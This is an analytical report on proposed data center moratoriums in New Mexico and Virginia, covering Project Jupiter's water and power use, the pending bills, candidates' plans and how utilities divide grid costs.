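"Water use" can mean water withdrawn or water consumed. Water withdrawn is everything a user takes from a river, a well or a pipe. Water consumed is the part that does not return to the local supply, usually because it evaporates. An office restroom withdraws water but consumes little of it if a treatment plant cleans the sewage and returns it to the river. A cooling tower consumes most of what it withdraws, because it removes heat by evaporating water.

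Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water because this takes relatively little electricity. A closed-loop system instead circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes. The liquid absorbs heat from the computers and carries it to outdoor equipment, where fans or refrigeration units release it into the air. The system needs a large first fill but only small top-offs after that. The fans and refrigeration use more electricity than evaporation would, especially in hot weather, and Santa Teresa, in the Chihuahuan Desert, has hot summers.

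The extra electricity can bring some of the water use back, because many power plants need water for cooling or pollution control. According to Maldonado's presentation, US data centers consumed 17 billion gallons directly and 211 billion gallons, about 12 times as much, through the electricity they used. A data center with closed-loop cooling can therefore appear to use very little water if nobody counts the power plant's use. Project Jupiter's power plant would be on the same site as the data center and draw on the same aquifer, whereas in most places the plant may be far away, on another river.

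### The company's figures and the critics' figures

The public argument began over the difference between the data center's water use and its power plant's. In 2025 the developers had promised that operations would use an average of 20,000 gallons of water a day. In April 2026 the Office of the State Engineer, which administers water rights, said the project would need nearly a million. Oracle then confirmed that the power plant would use additional water, unfit for drinking, from a nearby sod farm, partly to control air pollution from the turbines. County officials had thought that the 20,000 gallons covered the whole campus and that the sod farm's water was only for construction and a first fill.

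| Amount | What it covers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 gallons a day on average, 60,000 at most | Drinking-quality water for the whole campus | The contract with the county |
| Nearly 1 million gallons a day | The earlier plan with gas turbines | A project lawyer's informal remark to the State Engineer's office |
| About 11 million gallons, once | First fill of the cooling system and fuel cells | Oracle |
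| About 168,000 gallons a year | Top-offs of both systems | Oracle |
| About 2.2 million gallons a day | The most the sod farm may pump for commercial use | Online records of its water right |

The evidence for the million-gallon figure is weak. The State Engineer's office told Haussamen that the figure came from a conversation in February and that the office had neither requested nor received any documents. But the developers did not deny the figure, and Oracle confirmed in a statement that the power plant would use water beyond the 20,000 gallons. Even if accurate, the figure is for turbines that the developers no longer plan to build, so it does not apply to the current project.

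Oracle's favorite comparison, that Project Jupiter will use as much water as nine households, is based on a 15-year average. Pitcock (2026), in *Project Jupiter's Water Use*, adds the first fill to 15 years of top-offs, for a total of about 13.5 million gallons, or 900,000 gallons a year. Oracle assumes that a household uses 100,000 gallons a year. About four fifths of the water goes into the first fill, which equals a year's supply for 110 households. Each year's top-offs equal the annual use of about two households.

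The comparison also leaves out water for kitchens and restrooms. If they used the contract's full average of 20,000 gallons a day, they would take 7.3 million gallons a year, as much as 73 households and over 40 times the top-offs. Much of that water would drain to a treatment plant, so the project would withdraw it but not necessarily consume it.

Even with the kitchens and restrooms, these are small amounts for a project of this size. Tom's Hardware's *Project Jupiter AI data center build raises concerns about water usage* cites a report that the county's farms used 410,000 acre-feet in 2020. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so Project Jupiter's first fill is roughly 34 acre-feet. Across the state line, El Paso has allowed a Meta data center to use up to 1.5 million gallons a day, although the city expects it to average about 400,000.

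The local water supply is under strain. A water engineer at New Mexico State University told Michigan Public that groundwater levels are falling by more than one or two feet a year. A settlement that the US Supreme Court approved in 2026 requires New Mexico to retire 9,200 acres of irrigated farmland along the lower Rio Grande within a decade. The utility that serves Santa Teresa has about 8,000 accounts and a record of arsenic violations, and Maldonado says some families spend hundreds of dollars a month on bottled water. Residents have reason to distrust official assurances about water, however much the project ends up using.

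Critics make a better argument about the source of the non-potable water. State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson says the project only puts an existing right to a new use and takes no water from farmers. Colin Cox, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, replies that the sod farm has not been using all the water it is allowed. If so, a new customer could increase pumping without changing the legal limit. In October 2025, the farm's owner also asked the state for permission to drill an emergency well because some wells were failing and the remaining two could not supply both the farm and a "large-scale industrial project" (Haussamen, 2026, *Project Jupiter water use claim rankles opponents and supporters*).

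Oracle says the farm's total pumping, including the project's share, will stay below historical levels. Both this and Cox's point can be true if the farm used to pump much more than it has in recent years. Cadena adds that "non-potable" is mostly a legal label here, since the farm's wells and nearby household wells draw on the same aquifer.

With fuel cells, an enforceable limit on water use matters more than the expected amounts. The contract limits only potable water, because the word "potable" appeared in it after the vote. Chaparro has repeatedly asked for a limit on non-potable water as well. Oracle has published low figures for water use, but a fuel cell plant this large has almost no precedent, and the developers have already changed their power source once. If they expect to use so little water, a binding limit should barely restrict them.

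### Socorro, Santa Fe County and Raton

Other places in New Mexico acted before they had a project like Project Jupiter. Socorro County, in the center of the state, adopted a one-year pause on data centers after a developer had already dropped its proposal for one. As in Monterey Park, another company could still have applied under the same rules. The developer's departure also made the pause easier to adopt, because no applicant remained to object.

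Santa Fe County widened its moratorium to include smaller sites. That makes it harder for developers to avoid the moratorium by staying just under a size limit, as they can in New York. But a broad moratorium can also cover small server facilities that use little water or power, unless the county exempts them.

Officials in Raton, a small city near the Colorado border, postponed their decision. Postponing is the easiest course for a divided board, but it does less than a moratorium because it sets no date for new rules and doesn't commit anyone to writing them.

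Strict permanent rules can also take the place of a pause. Sanchez complained to The Daily Lobo that Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, had written data center guidelines so demanding that they amounted to a refusal. He doubts that any other kind of rules would satisfy opponents. Cadena, one of the lawmakers behind the statewide moratorium bill, says she wants to give governments time to put protections in place.

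### What a county can control

New Mexico's counties have considerable power over a data center before they approve it. They decide on zoning and building permits, including for microgrids, which need no certificate from the utility regulator. They can also refuse an industrial revenue bond or attach conditions to it. Doña Ana County used all of these powers in Project Jupiter's favor by approving the bonds, rezoning part of the site for industry, and reducing the building permit fees.

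The commissioners might have stopped the project by refusing the bonds, if the developers meant what they wrote in their application. Refusing would not have required a moratorium, and a developer has a much weaker claim to a tax exemption than to the use of its own land. They could also have delayed the vote until they had a complete contract, although they would have risked losing the investment.

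The county has fewer options now. Haussamen writes that it may have no authority to stop construction. If the developers broke their promises, the county could sue to cancel the tax agreement and then charge them ordinary property tax. But winning the suit could also cancel the limit on potable water, and the developers might abandon a half-built campus.

A county moratorium would not have given Doña Ana control over the rest of the project. The Environment Department decides on the air permit, and the State Engineer decides who may pump groundwater. Only the legislature, which wrote the microgrid exemption, can repeal it. So far, the land commissioner has refused the project more directly than any other official, but her authority covers only the state land in the pipeline's path.

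## New Mexico's moratorium bill for 2027

On July 2, 2026, four Democratic lawmakers announced a bill to stop new large data centers across New Mexico while the state writes rules for them. Three of them, Representatives Micaela Lara Cadena and Angelica Rubio and Senator Carrie Hamblen, come from Doña Ana County, where Project Jupiter is under construction. The fourth, Representative Eleanor Chávez, comes from Albuquerque. They plan to introduce the bill in the legislative session that opens on January 19, 2027. In early December, lawmakers were still working out how long the pause should last and what data centers would have to do once it ended.

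### A pause and two companion bills

The Los Alamos Daily Post's *State Lawmakers To Introduce Data Center Moratorium In Upcoming Legislative Session* carries the sponsors' news release. The bill would block new large-scale projects until the state had a framework for evaluating data centers' water use, energy demand, emissions, effects on ratepayers, and benefits to the community. The release includes no specific requirements for the framework and does not define "large-scale".

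Alongside the moratorium, the sponsors want to close the exemption in a 2025 law that appears to let microgrids avoid the renewable energy targets utilities must meet before 2045. They also want a measure to protect New Mexicans' data security, which the release mentions only briefly.

The microgrid measure could affect Project Jupiter more than the moratorium would. The moratorium would apply to new projects, and Project Jupiter is already under construction. But its developers had not started building the microgrid by mid-October, so lawmakers could still change the rules the microgrid has to meet.

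The 2027 bill could build on SB 235, the microgrid bill that passed the Senate in February 2026 and died in the House. SB 235 would have set renewable energy targets and required microgrids to report their total energy and water use to the Public Regulation Commission every year, according to the New Mexico Senate's *The Second Session of the 57th Legislature*. Those reports would help in Doña Ana County, where officials have mostly had to rely on the developers' own water figures. Los Alamos Daily Post's *Lawmaker* reports that developers could have met up to 10 percent of the renewable requirement by paying for solar power for low-income residents nearby. They could also have bought electricity from a utility if the purchase did not raise rates.

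Without the microgrid measure, another developer could build a gas-fueled power plant under the same exemption once a moratorium ended. The Los Alamos Daily Post reported in a headline that about a dozen data centers were in talks with the state. Senator Jeff Steinborn, who sponsored SB 235, said one planned for the southeast of the state could involve two gigawatts of natural gas. That is nearly the size of Project Jupiter. Many such talks come to nothing, but a second campus on this scale would add a great deal to the state's emissions.

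The sponsors have also talked to lawmakers in Maine, where the governor vetoed a moratorium because it lacked an exemption for one particular project. New Mexico's bill covers only new projects, which avoids the most obvious version of that dispute, but a smaller developer could still ask for an exemption. One smaller developer with a proposal in Grant County, in the southwest, spoke to the county commissioners in October before they approved a one-year pause, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County commissioners approve data center moratorium* (2026).

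### What the drafts leave open

Lara Cadena and Rubio presented their plan on August 11 to the Science, Technology and Telecommunications Committee, which studies issues between legislative sessions. They said they had not yet decided which data centers the moratorium should cover or how long it should last (Bowling, *New Mexico Democratic lawmakers discuss possibilities for proposed statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Residents had another chance to speak that month at a listening session that four state senators held to prepare for 2027 (Johnson, *Project Jupiter pushback continues as state senators prepare legislation*, 2026).

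The proposal had already influenced at least one county. Sierra County's commissioners met to vote on a resolution opposing large data centers, but one cited the statewide push and suggested a moratorium instead. The commissioners adopted an 18-month moratorium, News From The States reported.

On December 2, Gentin and Bates (2026) reported in *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* that lawmakers were still working on the length of the pause and the rules that would come after it.

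#### Size

At the August hearing, the sponsors distinguished data centers used for cloud storage from hyperscale AI data centers, which need far more energy and often come with their own power supply. The distinction makes sense in a debate but is hard to write into law. The same building can do both kinds of work, and an operator can change the mix after it opens, so a limit in megawatts is easier to check.

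In July, the environmental group Food & Water Watch published a report calling for a moratorium. The group estimates that a hyperscale data center uses as much energy as 100,000 to 2 million households, as Bowling reported in *Climate advocacy org urges New Mexico leaders to adopt data center moratorium* (2026). At 1.2 kilowatts per household, that is 120 to 2,400 MW. Any of the thresholds common in other states, from 20 to 100 MW, would cover every data center in that range. The choice of threshold matters mainly for smaller cloud data centers, which the sponsors seem less worried about. A 100 MW threshold would exempt most of these but would encourage developers to propose 99 MW projects, so the bill would also need to count neighboring buildings together, as New York's order does.

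#### Length

New Mexico's legislature meets for 60 days in odd-numbered years and 30 days in even-numbered ones. The 30-day sessions are mostly limited to the budget and subjects the governor allows, so SB 235 needed a message from Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham before the Senate could consider it in 2026.

This calendar would make it hard to pass legislation during a one-year pause. A pause from June 2027 to June 2028 would include only one regular session, which would last 30 days. If the new framework required legislation, the sponsors would need the governor's permission to bring it up in that session. A two-year pause would run past the next 60-day session, in early 2029, but developers would have to wait twice as long.

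Lawmakers could avoid the problem by putting the permanent rules in the 2027 bill or by ordering state agencies to write them by a deadline. The work on ground rules that Gentin and Bates describe would make either easier. But if the rules were ready in 2027, opponents could reasonably ask why the state still needed a pause. The best answer is probably that agencies need time to turn a law into detailed standards. Under SB 235, the Public Regulation Commission would have had until July 2027, more than a year after passage, to begin writing its microgrid rules.

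#### Projects under construction

The July announcement refers to "new" projects. Most people would not call Project Jupiter new, but the project still lacked a state air permit in November. If the bill bars agencies from issuing permits, as Maine's would have done, a careless definition of "new" could stop a campus where thousands of people are already working. If it bars only county approvals, Project Jupiter could proceed, but so could any other project that a county approves before the law takes effect. The sponsors could resolve this by specifying which approvals a project must hold, and by what date, to be exempt.

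#### Water rules

The New Mexico Legislature has published a list of possible water rules, which its Water and Natural Resources Committee received on August 31. Most come from recommendations for Texas, another dry state with many data center proposals. Among other things, New Mexico could:

- publish the location of each data center and data about it
- require drought plans
- map areas where water is scarce and limit use there
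- encourage or require the use of alternative water sources
- limit wastewater discharges
- protect nearby wells, springs and streams

The list also suggests rules on efficient water use, including "indirect" use by power plants. Such a rule would have prevented much of the confusion over Project Jupiter's water. Protecting nearby wells would also help there, because the county's contract does not limit non-potable water.

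### Should the rules come first?

Rubio's main argument is that New Mexico "cannot keep saying yes before we understand what we are saying yes to". She and Lara Cadena use Project Jupiter as their example, arguing that the county rushed to approve it and has since struggled to answer questions about water and emissions.

The example is strong evidence against hurried approvals, but not all of it supports a statewide halt. The state could require a complete application and a minimum review period before any county votes on industrial revenue bonds, while still allowing data centers to apply. But such a law would not address the microgrid exemption or the strain on groundwater, and more review time would do little for counties that lack the staff to evaluate a $165 billion proposal.

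Rubio also compared data centers to oil and gas, and said companies had promised New Mexicans lasting jobs for generations. But oil and gas provides a large share of the state's revenue, while Project Jupiter will pay only a small fraction of normal property tax.

Republicans on the committee doubted that a pause would accomplish much. Representative Joshua Hernandez of Rio Rancho asked, partly as a joke, where people's cat pictures would go. He meant that people will keep using online services, so the data centers behind them will be built in New Mexico or somewhere else, and the jobs and investment will go to the same place.

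The sponsors replied that storing photographs takes much less energy than the AI campuses they want to pause. This addresses the joke about photographs but is weaker against the argument that projects will move elsewhere, because demand for AI will not disappear either. Whether a move matters depends on the type of harm. If a data center goes to Texas, New Mexico keeps the groundwater, but the climate benefits only if the power supply in Texas is cleaner than the one the developer would have built in New Mexico.

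Senator Jay Block, also from Rio Rancho, asked whether the sponsors had formally analyzed how much investment, tax revenue and construction work the state would lose during the pause. According to Searchlight New Mexico, the sponsors replied that the legislation was still changing and that they would do any necessary analysis before the session.

Block's request is reasonable, but the result would depend heavily on whether the analysis assumes developers would wait out a pause or leave. In the legislature's worked example, $17 billion of data center construction brings the state $414 million in gross receipts tax. Delaying that money by a year would cost the state about $20 million at 5 percent interest, while losing the developer for good would cost it all $414 million. A useful analysis would need evidence about how many developers would wait, and would weigh the losses against what the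 state might gain from better terms. The distinction also matters for jobs, since a delayed project still employs people later.

Lara Cadena questioned whether the jobs were going to New Mexicans, telling the committee that she had not seen a single New Mexico license plate in the site's parking lots. She also said the jobs were not union jobs. Some of the workers were local, at least by October, when about one in seven came from Doña Ana County. But an economic analysis that counted every construction job as local would still overstate the loss from a pause.

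She was also concerned about the students at Santa Teresa High School, who she said were the nearest large group of people to the site. Their exposure to pollution depends on the air permit, which the Environment Department can refuse or tighten without a moratorium.

### Could data centers pay for New Mexico's grid?

The most detailed case against a moratorium came from PNM, the state's largest electric utility. Laurie Williams, a PNM senior vice president, told the Water and Natural Resources Committee on July 13 that data centers could help pay to modernize the grid, as Bowling reported in *Energy leaders tell New Mexico lawmakers large users like data centers* (2026). State law requires utilities to reach 50 percent renewable electricity by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040, which means building new power plants and transmission lines. Williams argued that households would pay less of the cost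 if several very large customers shared it.

This can work because much of a utility's spending does not depend on how much electricity it sells. A hypothetical utility that spends $500 million a year on its network and sells 10 million megawatt-hours has to collect $50 per megawatt-hour to cover the network. If a 100 MW data center connects and runs at full power all year, it uses 876,000 megawatt-hours and, at the same rate, pays $43.8 million toward the network.

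| Situation | Network cost per year | Left for other customers | Change for a home using 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Data center needs $20 million a year in upgrades | $520 million | $476.2 million | Saves about $25 |
| Data center needs $70 million a year in upgrades | $570 million | $526.2 million | Pays about $28 more |
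| Data center closes after $20 million a year in upgrades | $520 million | $520 million | Pays about $21 more |

Households gain only if the data center pays more than it costs to serve, and keeps paying until the utility has paid for the upgrades. An October 2025 briefing published by the New Mexico Legislature lists the ways this can go wrong, including "phantom" load (requests from projects that never open) and stranded assets (equipment that no longer has a customer to pay for it).

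Williams said PNM would deal with these risks through a large-load tariff, which it planned to file with the Public Regulation Commission by the end of 2026. The tariff would require minimum payments from large customers and charge an exit fee to those that leave early. In the example, a high enough minimum payment would prevent the loss in the third row, and an exit fee would prevent the loss in the last row. Williams urged lawmakers to pass protections for water and costs, "not prohibitions".

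Lara Cadena replied that New Mexico did not have those protections yet, and asked whether lawmakers should trust the industry to act first. Her reply is a good one while the tariff is only a plan awaiting the commission's approval. PNM's terms would also apply only to its own customers, and other utilities serve much of the south and east. Once the commission approves strong terms for every utility, the ratepayer argument for a pause will be much weaker, but the tariffs will not protect groundwater.

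PNM also has an interest in the outcome, because regulated utilities earn a return on their grid investments. Williams may still be right about bills, but the commission should check her estimates before relying on them.

Her argument does not apply to Project Jupiter, which will not connect to the public grid and so will not help pay for it. When Lara Cadena raised this, Williams agreed that the 2025 law had created a loophole for microgrids and said she was talking only about customers that connect to the grid. On this point the utility and the moratorium's sponsors want similar things. If closing the exemption made private gas plants less attractive, more data centers might connect to PNM and share its costs, but they would also add to demand on the grid, making the tariff more important.

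### Haaland, Hull and Leger Fernández

Term limits barred Lujan Grisham from running for governor again in 2026. The Democratic nominee, former US Interior Secretary Deb Haaland, supported a pause, while the Republican, Gregg Hull, opposed one. Both had taken these positions by early July, within days of the sponsors' announcement.

Haaland released an eight-point plan on September 17. *Haaland's eight-point plan takes aim at New Mexico's data center boom* (Jones, 2026) reports that on her first day in office she would sign an executive order pausing new large-scale projects until protections were in place and agencies had finished any necessary rules. Her standards would be a statewide minimum, so counties could adopt stricter ones or ban data centers.

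A week later, US Representative Teresa Leger Fernández, a Democrat running for re-election, called for a moratorium with six principles of her own. Jones (2026) notes in *U.S. Rep. Teresa Leger Fernández wants New Mexico to hit pause* that several of her priorities match Haaland's.

| Subject | Haaland's plan | Leger Fernández's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Closed-loop systems | No harm to local water resources |
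| Power | Developers build their own renewable energy, under zero-carbon standards | Energy that meets the state's renewable and zero-carbon requirements |
| Jobs | New Mexico workers, with union jobs, prevailing wages and apprenticeships | Well-paid union jobs |
| Community | Consultation with communities and tribes, and community benefits | Community approval and consultation before permits and construction |
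| Public money | Developers that miss the standards repay state business aid | No taxpayer subsidies |
| Cleanup | Bonds to pay for dismantling the site | Not among the six principles |
| End of the pause | When protections and rules are in place | When companies meet the principles |

The two plans differ most on public money. Leger Fernández would rule out subsidies, presumably including the property tax exemption that Project Jupiter received through industrial revenue bonds. Haaland would let developers receive state aid but take it back if they broke the rules. Leger Fernández's principles are harder to turn into an end date for a moratorium, because some companies might meet them and others might not. As a member of Congress, she has no vote on the state bill.

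Haaland's requirement that developers build their own renewable energy could conflict with PNM's hopes. Developers who built it on separate microgrids would produce cleaner power than Project Jupiter but contribute nothing to the public grid. The state could get both cleaner power and a contribution to the grid if developers connected to it under a good tariff. Her closed-loop cooling requirement would save water at the data center, but it would not limit the water used by the center's power plant unless the state added a rule on indirect use.

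Hull argued that a moratorium would signal to businesses that New Mexico was closed to new industries. He said the state should judge each project individually, with "real accountability" for water, energy and community input. The sponsors list largely the same concerns, but they and Hull disagree over whether counties should keep approving projects while the state writes the rules. Hull's position has the same difficulty as PNM's, because Doña Ana County did judge projects one by one, under the rules that everyone now wants to improve.

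Donations from people connected to Project Jupiter also became an issue in the campaign. People whose details matched those of leaders at Oracle and Clayco, the company building the campus, gave Haaland about $75,000, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Data center leaders donate to Haaland* (2026). Oracle itself gave another $12,400. Hull called Haaland's support for a moratorium "suspicious" and said her press conference was an attempt at damage control.

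The timing of the press conference fits his accusation, but Haaland had supported a pause in July, more than two months earlier. The press conference added the promise of a first-day order. ICT's *New Mexico Dem governor nominee Haaland announces data center moratorium executive order* (2026) also reported her statement that donations would not influence her. A better question for her was what she would do about Project Jupiter, since a pause on new projects would not affect Oracle's campus.

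Accounts differ on the order's scope. Jones describes it as covering new large-scale projects, while Buffalo's Fire's *Deb Haaland backs data center moratorium on 'day one' if elected* (2026) describes a pause on data center construction and development in general. The narrower version is more likely because it matches Haaland's plan and the sponsors' bill.

### What a first-day order could do

A governor who takes office on January 1 could issue an order 18 days before the session opens. New York's order, which holds back state environmental permits, provides a model. A similar order in New Mexico could cover air permits, which the Environment Department issues. That would make it hard for a gas-fueled microgrid to proceed.

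The order would be less effective against a data center that bought power from a utility and water from a city. Such a project might need little from the state beyond a permit for backup generators, and the county would handle its zoning and any revenue bonds. Counties get these powers from state law, so the legislature can suspend them, but a governor alone probably can't.

An order imposing a pause until lawmakers passed protections would also give developers and their allies a reason to help write the rules quickly during the session. Opponents of a bill can normally win by delaying it, as they did with SB 235 in the House, but with a pause already in force, delay would prolong it.

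### The 60-day session

The 2027 session opens on January 19 and ends at noon on March 20, and lawmakers can introduce most bills only in the first 30 days. Unlike in a short session, they do not need the governor's permission to take up a moratorium. The session is also a month longer than in 2026, which could help the sponsors. SB 235 reached the House with only days left in the 2026 session, but a bill that passed the Senate by the same date in 2027 would have about five weeks left.

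Committees in each chamber have to approve the bill before it gets a floor vote. In the Senate, the majority leader largely controls which bills come up and when. Linda Trujillo took over that job from Peter Wirth after the 2026 session. Johnson (2026), in *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation*, expects data centers to be part of her agenda.

Democrats had majorities of 26–16 in the Senate and 44–26 in the House during the 2026 session, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 New Mexico legislative session*. SB 235 passed the Senate 22–20, with four Democrats against it. The Senate was not up for election in November, so most of the senators who voted on that bill will vote on the moratorium. A moratorium is a stronger measure than SB 235's renewable energy target, and if it lost one more Democrat and gained no Republicans, the vote would be tied. The lieutenant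 governor, who was elected on the same ticket as the governor, breaks ties.

The House is harder to predict. All 70 of its seats were on the ballot in November, and it never held a floor vote on SB 235. Three of the moratorium's four sponsors serve there, but so does Nathan Small, a Democrat who supports Project Jupiter.

Most New Mexico laws take effect 90 days after the session ends, which would be June 18, 2027. Developers would then have five months from the opening of the session to get approvals before the pause began, and approvals in Doña Ana County took only five weeks. An emergency clause would let the pause start as soon as the governor signed the bill, but it requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 28 senators and 47 representatives. Even with every Democrat in favor, the 2026 Democratic majorities were two votes short in the Senate and three short in the House.

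Overriding a veto also takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, so a governor who shared Hull's view could stop the bill unless some Republicans supported it. During the session, the governor has three days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays. For bills that arrive in the last three days, the deadline is 20 days after adjournment, or April 9. The governor can block one of those late bills by not signing it, after lawmakers have gone home. To leave time for an override vote, the sponsors would need to get the moratorium through both chambers by about mid-March.

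## Virginia: pause bills and the question of who pays for power

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, so a pause there would interrupt an established industry, whereas Maine and New Mexico debated moratoriums while large data centers were still new to them. Virginia lawmakers have at least two pause bills to consider in the session that opens in January 2027. Both came out of a long argument about electricity, and the case for them depends heavily on whether data centers raise other people's power bills and whether better rates could prevent that.

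### A quarter of the state's electricity

Estimates of Virginia's share of data centers vary with the measure. WTKR's *Virginia state senator calls for data center moratorium* cites an estimate of 35 percent of the world's total, which may count only the largest sites. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which studies state programs for the legislature, measured electrical capacity, and in 2024 it put Virginia at 13 percent of the world's working capacity and a quarter of that in the Americas. Capacity is the more useful measure for questions about power, because one large campus can use as much electricity as dozens of small facilities.

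The Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded research group, estimated that data centers used about 26 percent of Virginia's electricity in 2023. That was the highest share of any state and almost six times the national figure of 4.4 percent.

Virginia belongs to PJM, a regional grid that covers all or part of 13 states. *Virginia SB 253*, a summary of PJM's 2025 forecast by the data center contractor Introl, reports that peak demand across the region would grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 94 percent of the increase. In the area around Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, data centers would add more than 20,000 MW by 2037. That equals the average demand of about 17 million homes, several times as many as Virginia has. Some of this growth may never happen, since the forecasts rest partly on developers' own plans.

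Counties and cities decide where most of these data centers go. In *General Assembly nixes bills that required data centers to get SCC certificate*, Heckt (2026) describes how these decisions, which Virginians long treated as local, now affect power supplies and bills across the state. A county that approves a data center collects the property tax, while utility customers elsewhere may share the cost of the power lines.

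### HB 1515 would wait for the grid to catch up

Delegate Irene Shin, a Democrat from Fairfax County, introduced the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) in January 2026. The bill would bar local governments from giving final approval to a rezoning, special exception, special use permit, site plan or plan of development for a new data center. The pause would end once utilities had met "all pending requests" from data centers to connect to distribution service, or on July 1, 2028, whichever came first.

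The bill borrows its definition of a data center, including the 1 MW threshold, from a property tax section of the tax code. *Taxation of Data Centers* (Williams and Rivard, 2023) quotes a state definition that refers to equipment for handling "at least one megawatt" of power and cooling. Borrowing a definition saves drafting time, but a revision to the tax section could unintentionally change what the moratorium covers. Lawmakers sometimes revise that section for tax reasons, as the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2428* (2025) proposed to do for cryptocurrency mining.

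The main argument for the bill, given in the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Two Bills with potential to pause data center approvals*, is that infrastructure should catch up before local governments approve more data centers. Developers in northern Virginia have finished many that are still waiting for power, and more are under construction. A Stafford resident made the same point in comments to the Virginia House of Delegates, adding that the pause was not "opposition to technology or economic growth".

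The pause would probably last until its end date in July 2028, because the grid is very unlikely to meet every request before then. The bill counts requests across the whole state, so a backlog near Washington could prolong the pause in a rural county with spare power. It also doesn't say whether requests that arrive during the pause count as "pending". If they do, a single developer could keep the pause going until 2028 by filing a new request.

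HB 1515 would also impose a pause that Virginia's counties probably can't impose themselves, because Dillon's Rule limits them to powers the state has granted. The pause would be mandatory even for counties that want a data center.

The bill never got a recorded vote. The House Rules Committee postponed it to 2027 by voice vote on February 6, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026), which is why some trackers listed it as failed and others as still pending. Four days later, Virginia Mercury's *Virginia legislators cast a wide net on energy* (2026) concluded that legislators had no intention of stopping the data center boom, even temporarily.

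Virginia's laws normally take effect on July 1, so the pause in HB 1515 would have lasted up to two years if lawmakers had passed the bill in 2026. If they pass the same text in 2027, the pause will last one year at most.

### Senator Perry's path to a three-year moratorium

Russet Perry, a Democratic state senator from Loudoun County, did not initially support a pause. In early 2025 she said she wanted rules that were fair to ratepayers and was not trying to stop development, according to Bisnow's *Virginia Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Push To Stem Data Center Growth*. Lawmakers had put off every data center bill in 2024 to wait for JLARC's study, and she argued that they now had a duty to act.

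Cardinal News' *New governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026) reports that only seven of about two dozen data center bills survived Virginia's 2025 session. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican who thought data centers were a local matter, vetoed one that would have made developers study a project's effects on its surroundings. Shin also proposed that year that the State Corporation Commission (SCC), Virginia's utility regulator, put data centers in their own class of customers. Cardinal News noted that by the time lawmakers finished amending her bill and a similar one, neither contained the words "data center".

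The 2026 session was busier. MultiState (2026) counted 61 data center bills, of which 15 went to the new governor, Abigail Spanberger, and 46 carried over to 2027. Two failed bills would have let the SCC review very large electricity users before they connected. Under Delegate Josh Thomas's version, HB 155, the commission would have considered the environment, reliability and whether enough infrastructure existed. Such a review would have let the state judge projects individually, without a moratorium.

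On October 13, 2026, Perry released a draft of SB 843, which would pause data centers for three years. Senator Danica Roem, a Democrat from Prince William County, joined her in filing it. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026) describes it as one of several bills for January that would temporarily halt data center development.

| | HB 1515 | SB 843 |
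|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Irene Shin (Democrat) | Russet Perry and Danica Roem (Democrats) |
| End of the pause | July 1, 2028, or earlier if utilities meet all pending requests | July 1, 2030 |
| Longest pause if passed in 2027 | One year | Three years |
| Size threshold | 1 MW, through the tax code | None reported |
| Local approvals | Halted | Halted |
| State approvals | Continue | Halted, including those for grid connections and on-site power |
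| Position in early December 2026 | Carried over from 2026 | Filed for the 2027 session |

The bills treat the backlog in almost opposite ways. HB 1515 would still let the state connect data centers that already have local approval, and the pause could end early if the state connected them all. SB 843 would stop the state from issuing any permit or other approval for a data center's electric service, interconnection or on-site generation, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). A developer with a finished building and no power could therefore have to wait until 2030 for electricity, depending on which approvals it already had. SB 843 would do more to limit demand in the next few years, but it would be harder on companies that had followed the rules.

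Perry defended the bill by citing rising electric bills and transmission lines that threaten homes, schools, churches and farms. She said the state could not "keep rubber-stamping" data centers when it couldn't manage the ones it had.

Support for a pause is bipartisan. Senator Glen Sturtevant, a Republican from the Chesterfield County area, asked Spanberger to stop approvals and development by executive order. WTKR reported that he argued projects should not advance while Virginia was still deciding whether it could accommodate them. On October 24, hundreds of people rallied in Richmond for a moratorium, with energy costs among their main complaints (Nwoko, *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers*, 2026). Spanberger's September plan addressed secrecy around data centers but did not include a moratorium, according to *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (Williamsburg Yorktown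 Daily, 2026).

### How utilities divide the cost of lines and plants

A utility adds up what it spends on power plants and lines, and its regulator divides the total among groups of customers. A new data center increases the total but also pays a share of it. Other customers' bills go up or down depending on whether the data center adds more to the total than it pays.

Suppose a utility's plants and lines cost $1.8 billion a year and its existing customers use 9,000 MW in the peak hour, which is $200,000 per megawatt. A data center campus then connects and uses 1,000 MW day and night. If the regulator divides costs by use in the peak hour, the campus accounts for 1,000 of 10,000 MW and pays 10 percent of the cost of all plants and lines, both existing and new.

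| Situation | Total cost per year | Campus pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campus | $1.8 billion | Nothing | $1.8 billion |
| Campus needs $100 million a year of new equipment | $1.9 billion | $190 million | $1.71 billion |
| Campus needs $400 million a year of new equipment | $2.2 billion | $220 million | $1.98 billion |
| Same $400 million, divided by year-round use | $2.2 billion | $400 million | $1.8 billion |

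When the grid has room, the campus needs little new equipment and helps pay for what is already there, so other customers pay 5 percent less. PNM described this benefit to New Mexico's lawmakers. When the utility has to build a lot, other customers pay 10 percent more under the same rule, and the campus covers only a little over half of the $400 million in costs it has added.

Under this rule, other customers pay more whenever a new megawatt costs more than the average existing one, which is $200,000 a year in this case. New equipment often costs more because the utility bought the old equipment at lower prices and customers have already paid off part of it. So a data center connecting now may raise bills even if an identical one lowered them ten years ago.

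The last row changes only the method of dividing costs. Homes need much more power on very hot or cold days than on average, while a data center's demand hardly varies. If existing customers average 4,500 MW over the year, the campus uses 1,000 of 5,500 MW, or about 18 percent. Its share of the bill rises to $400 million, which happens to equal the cost it added.

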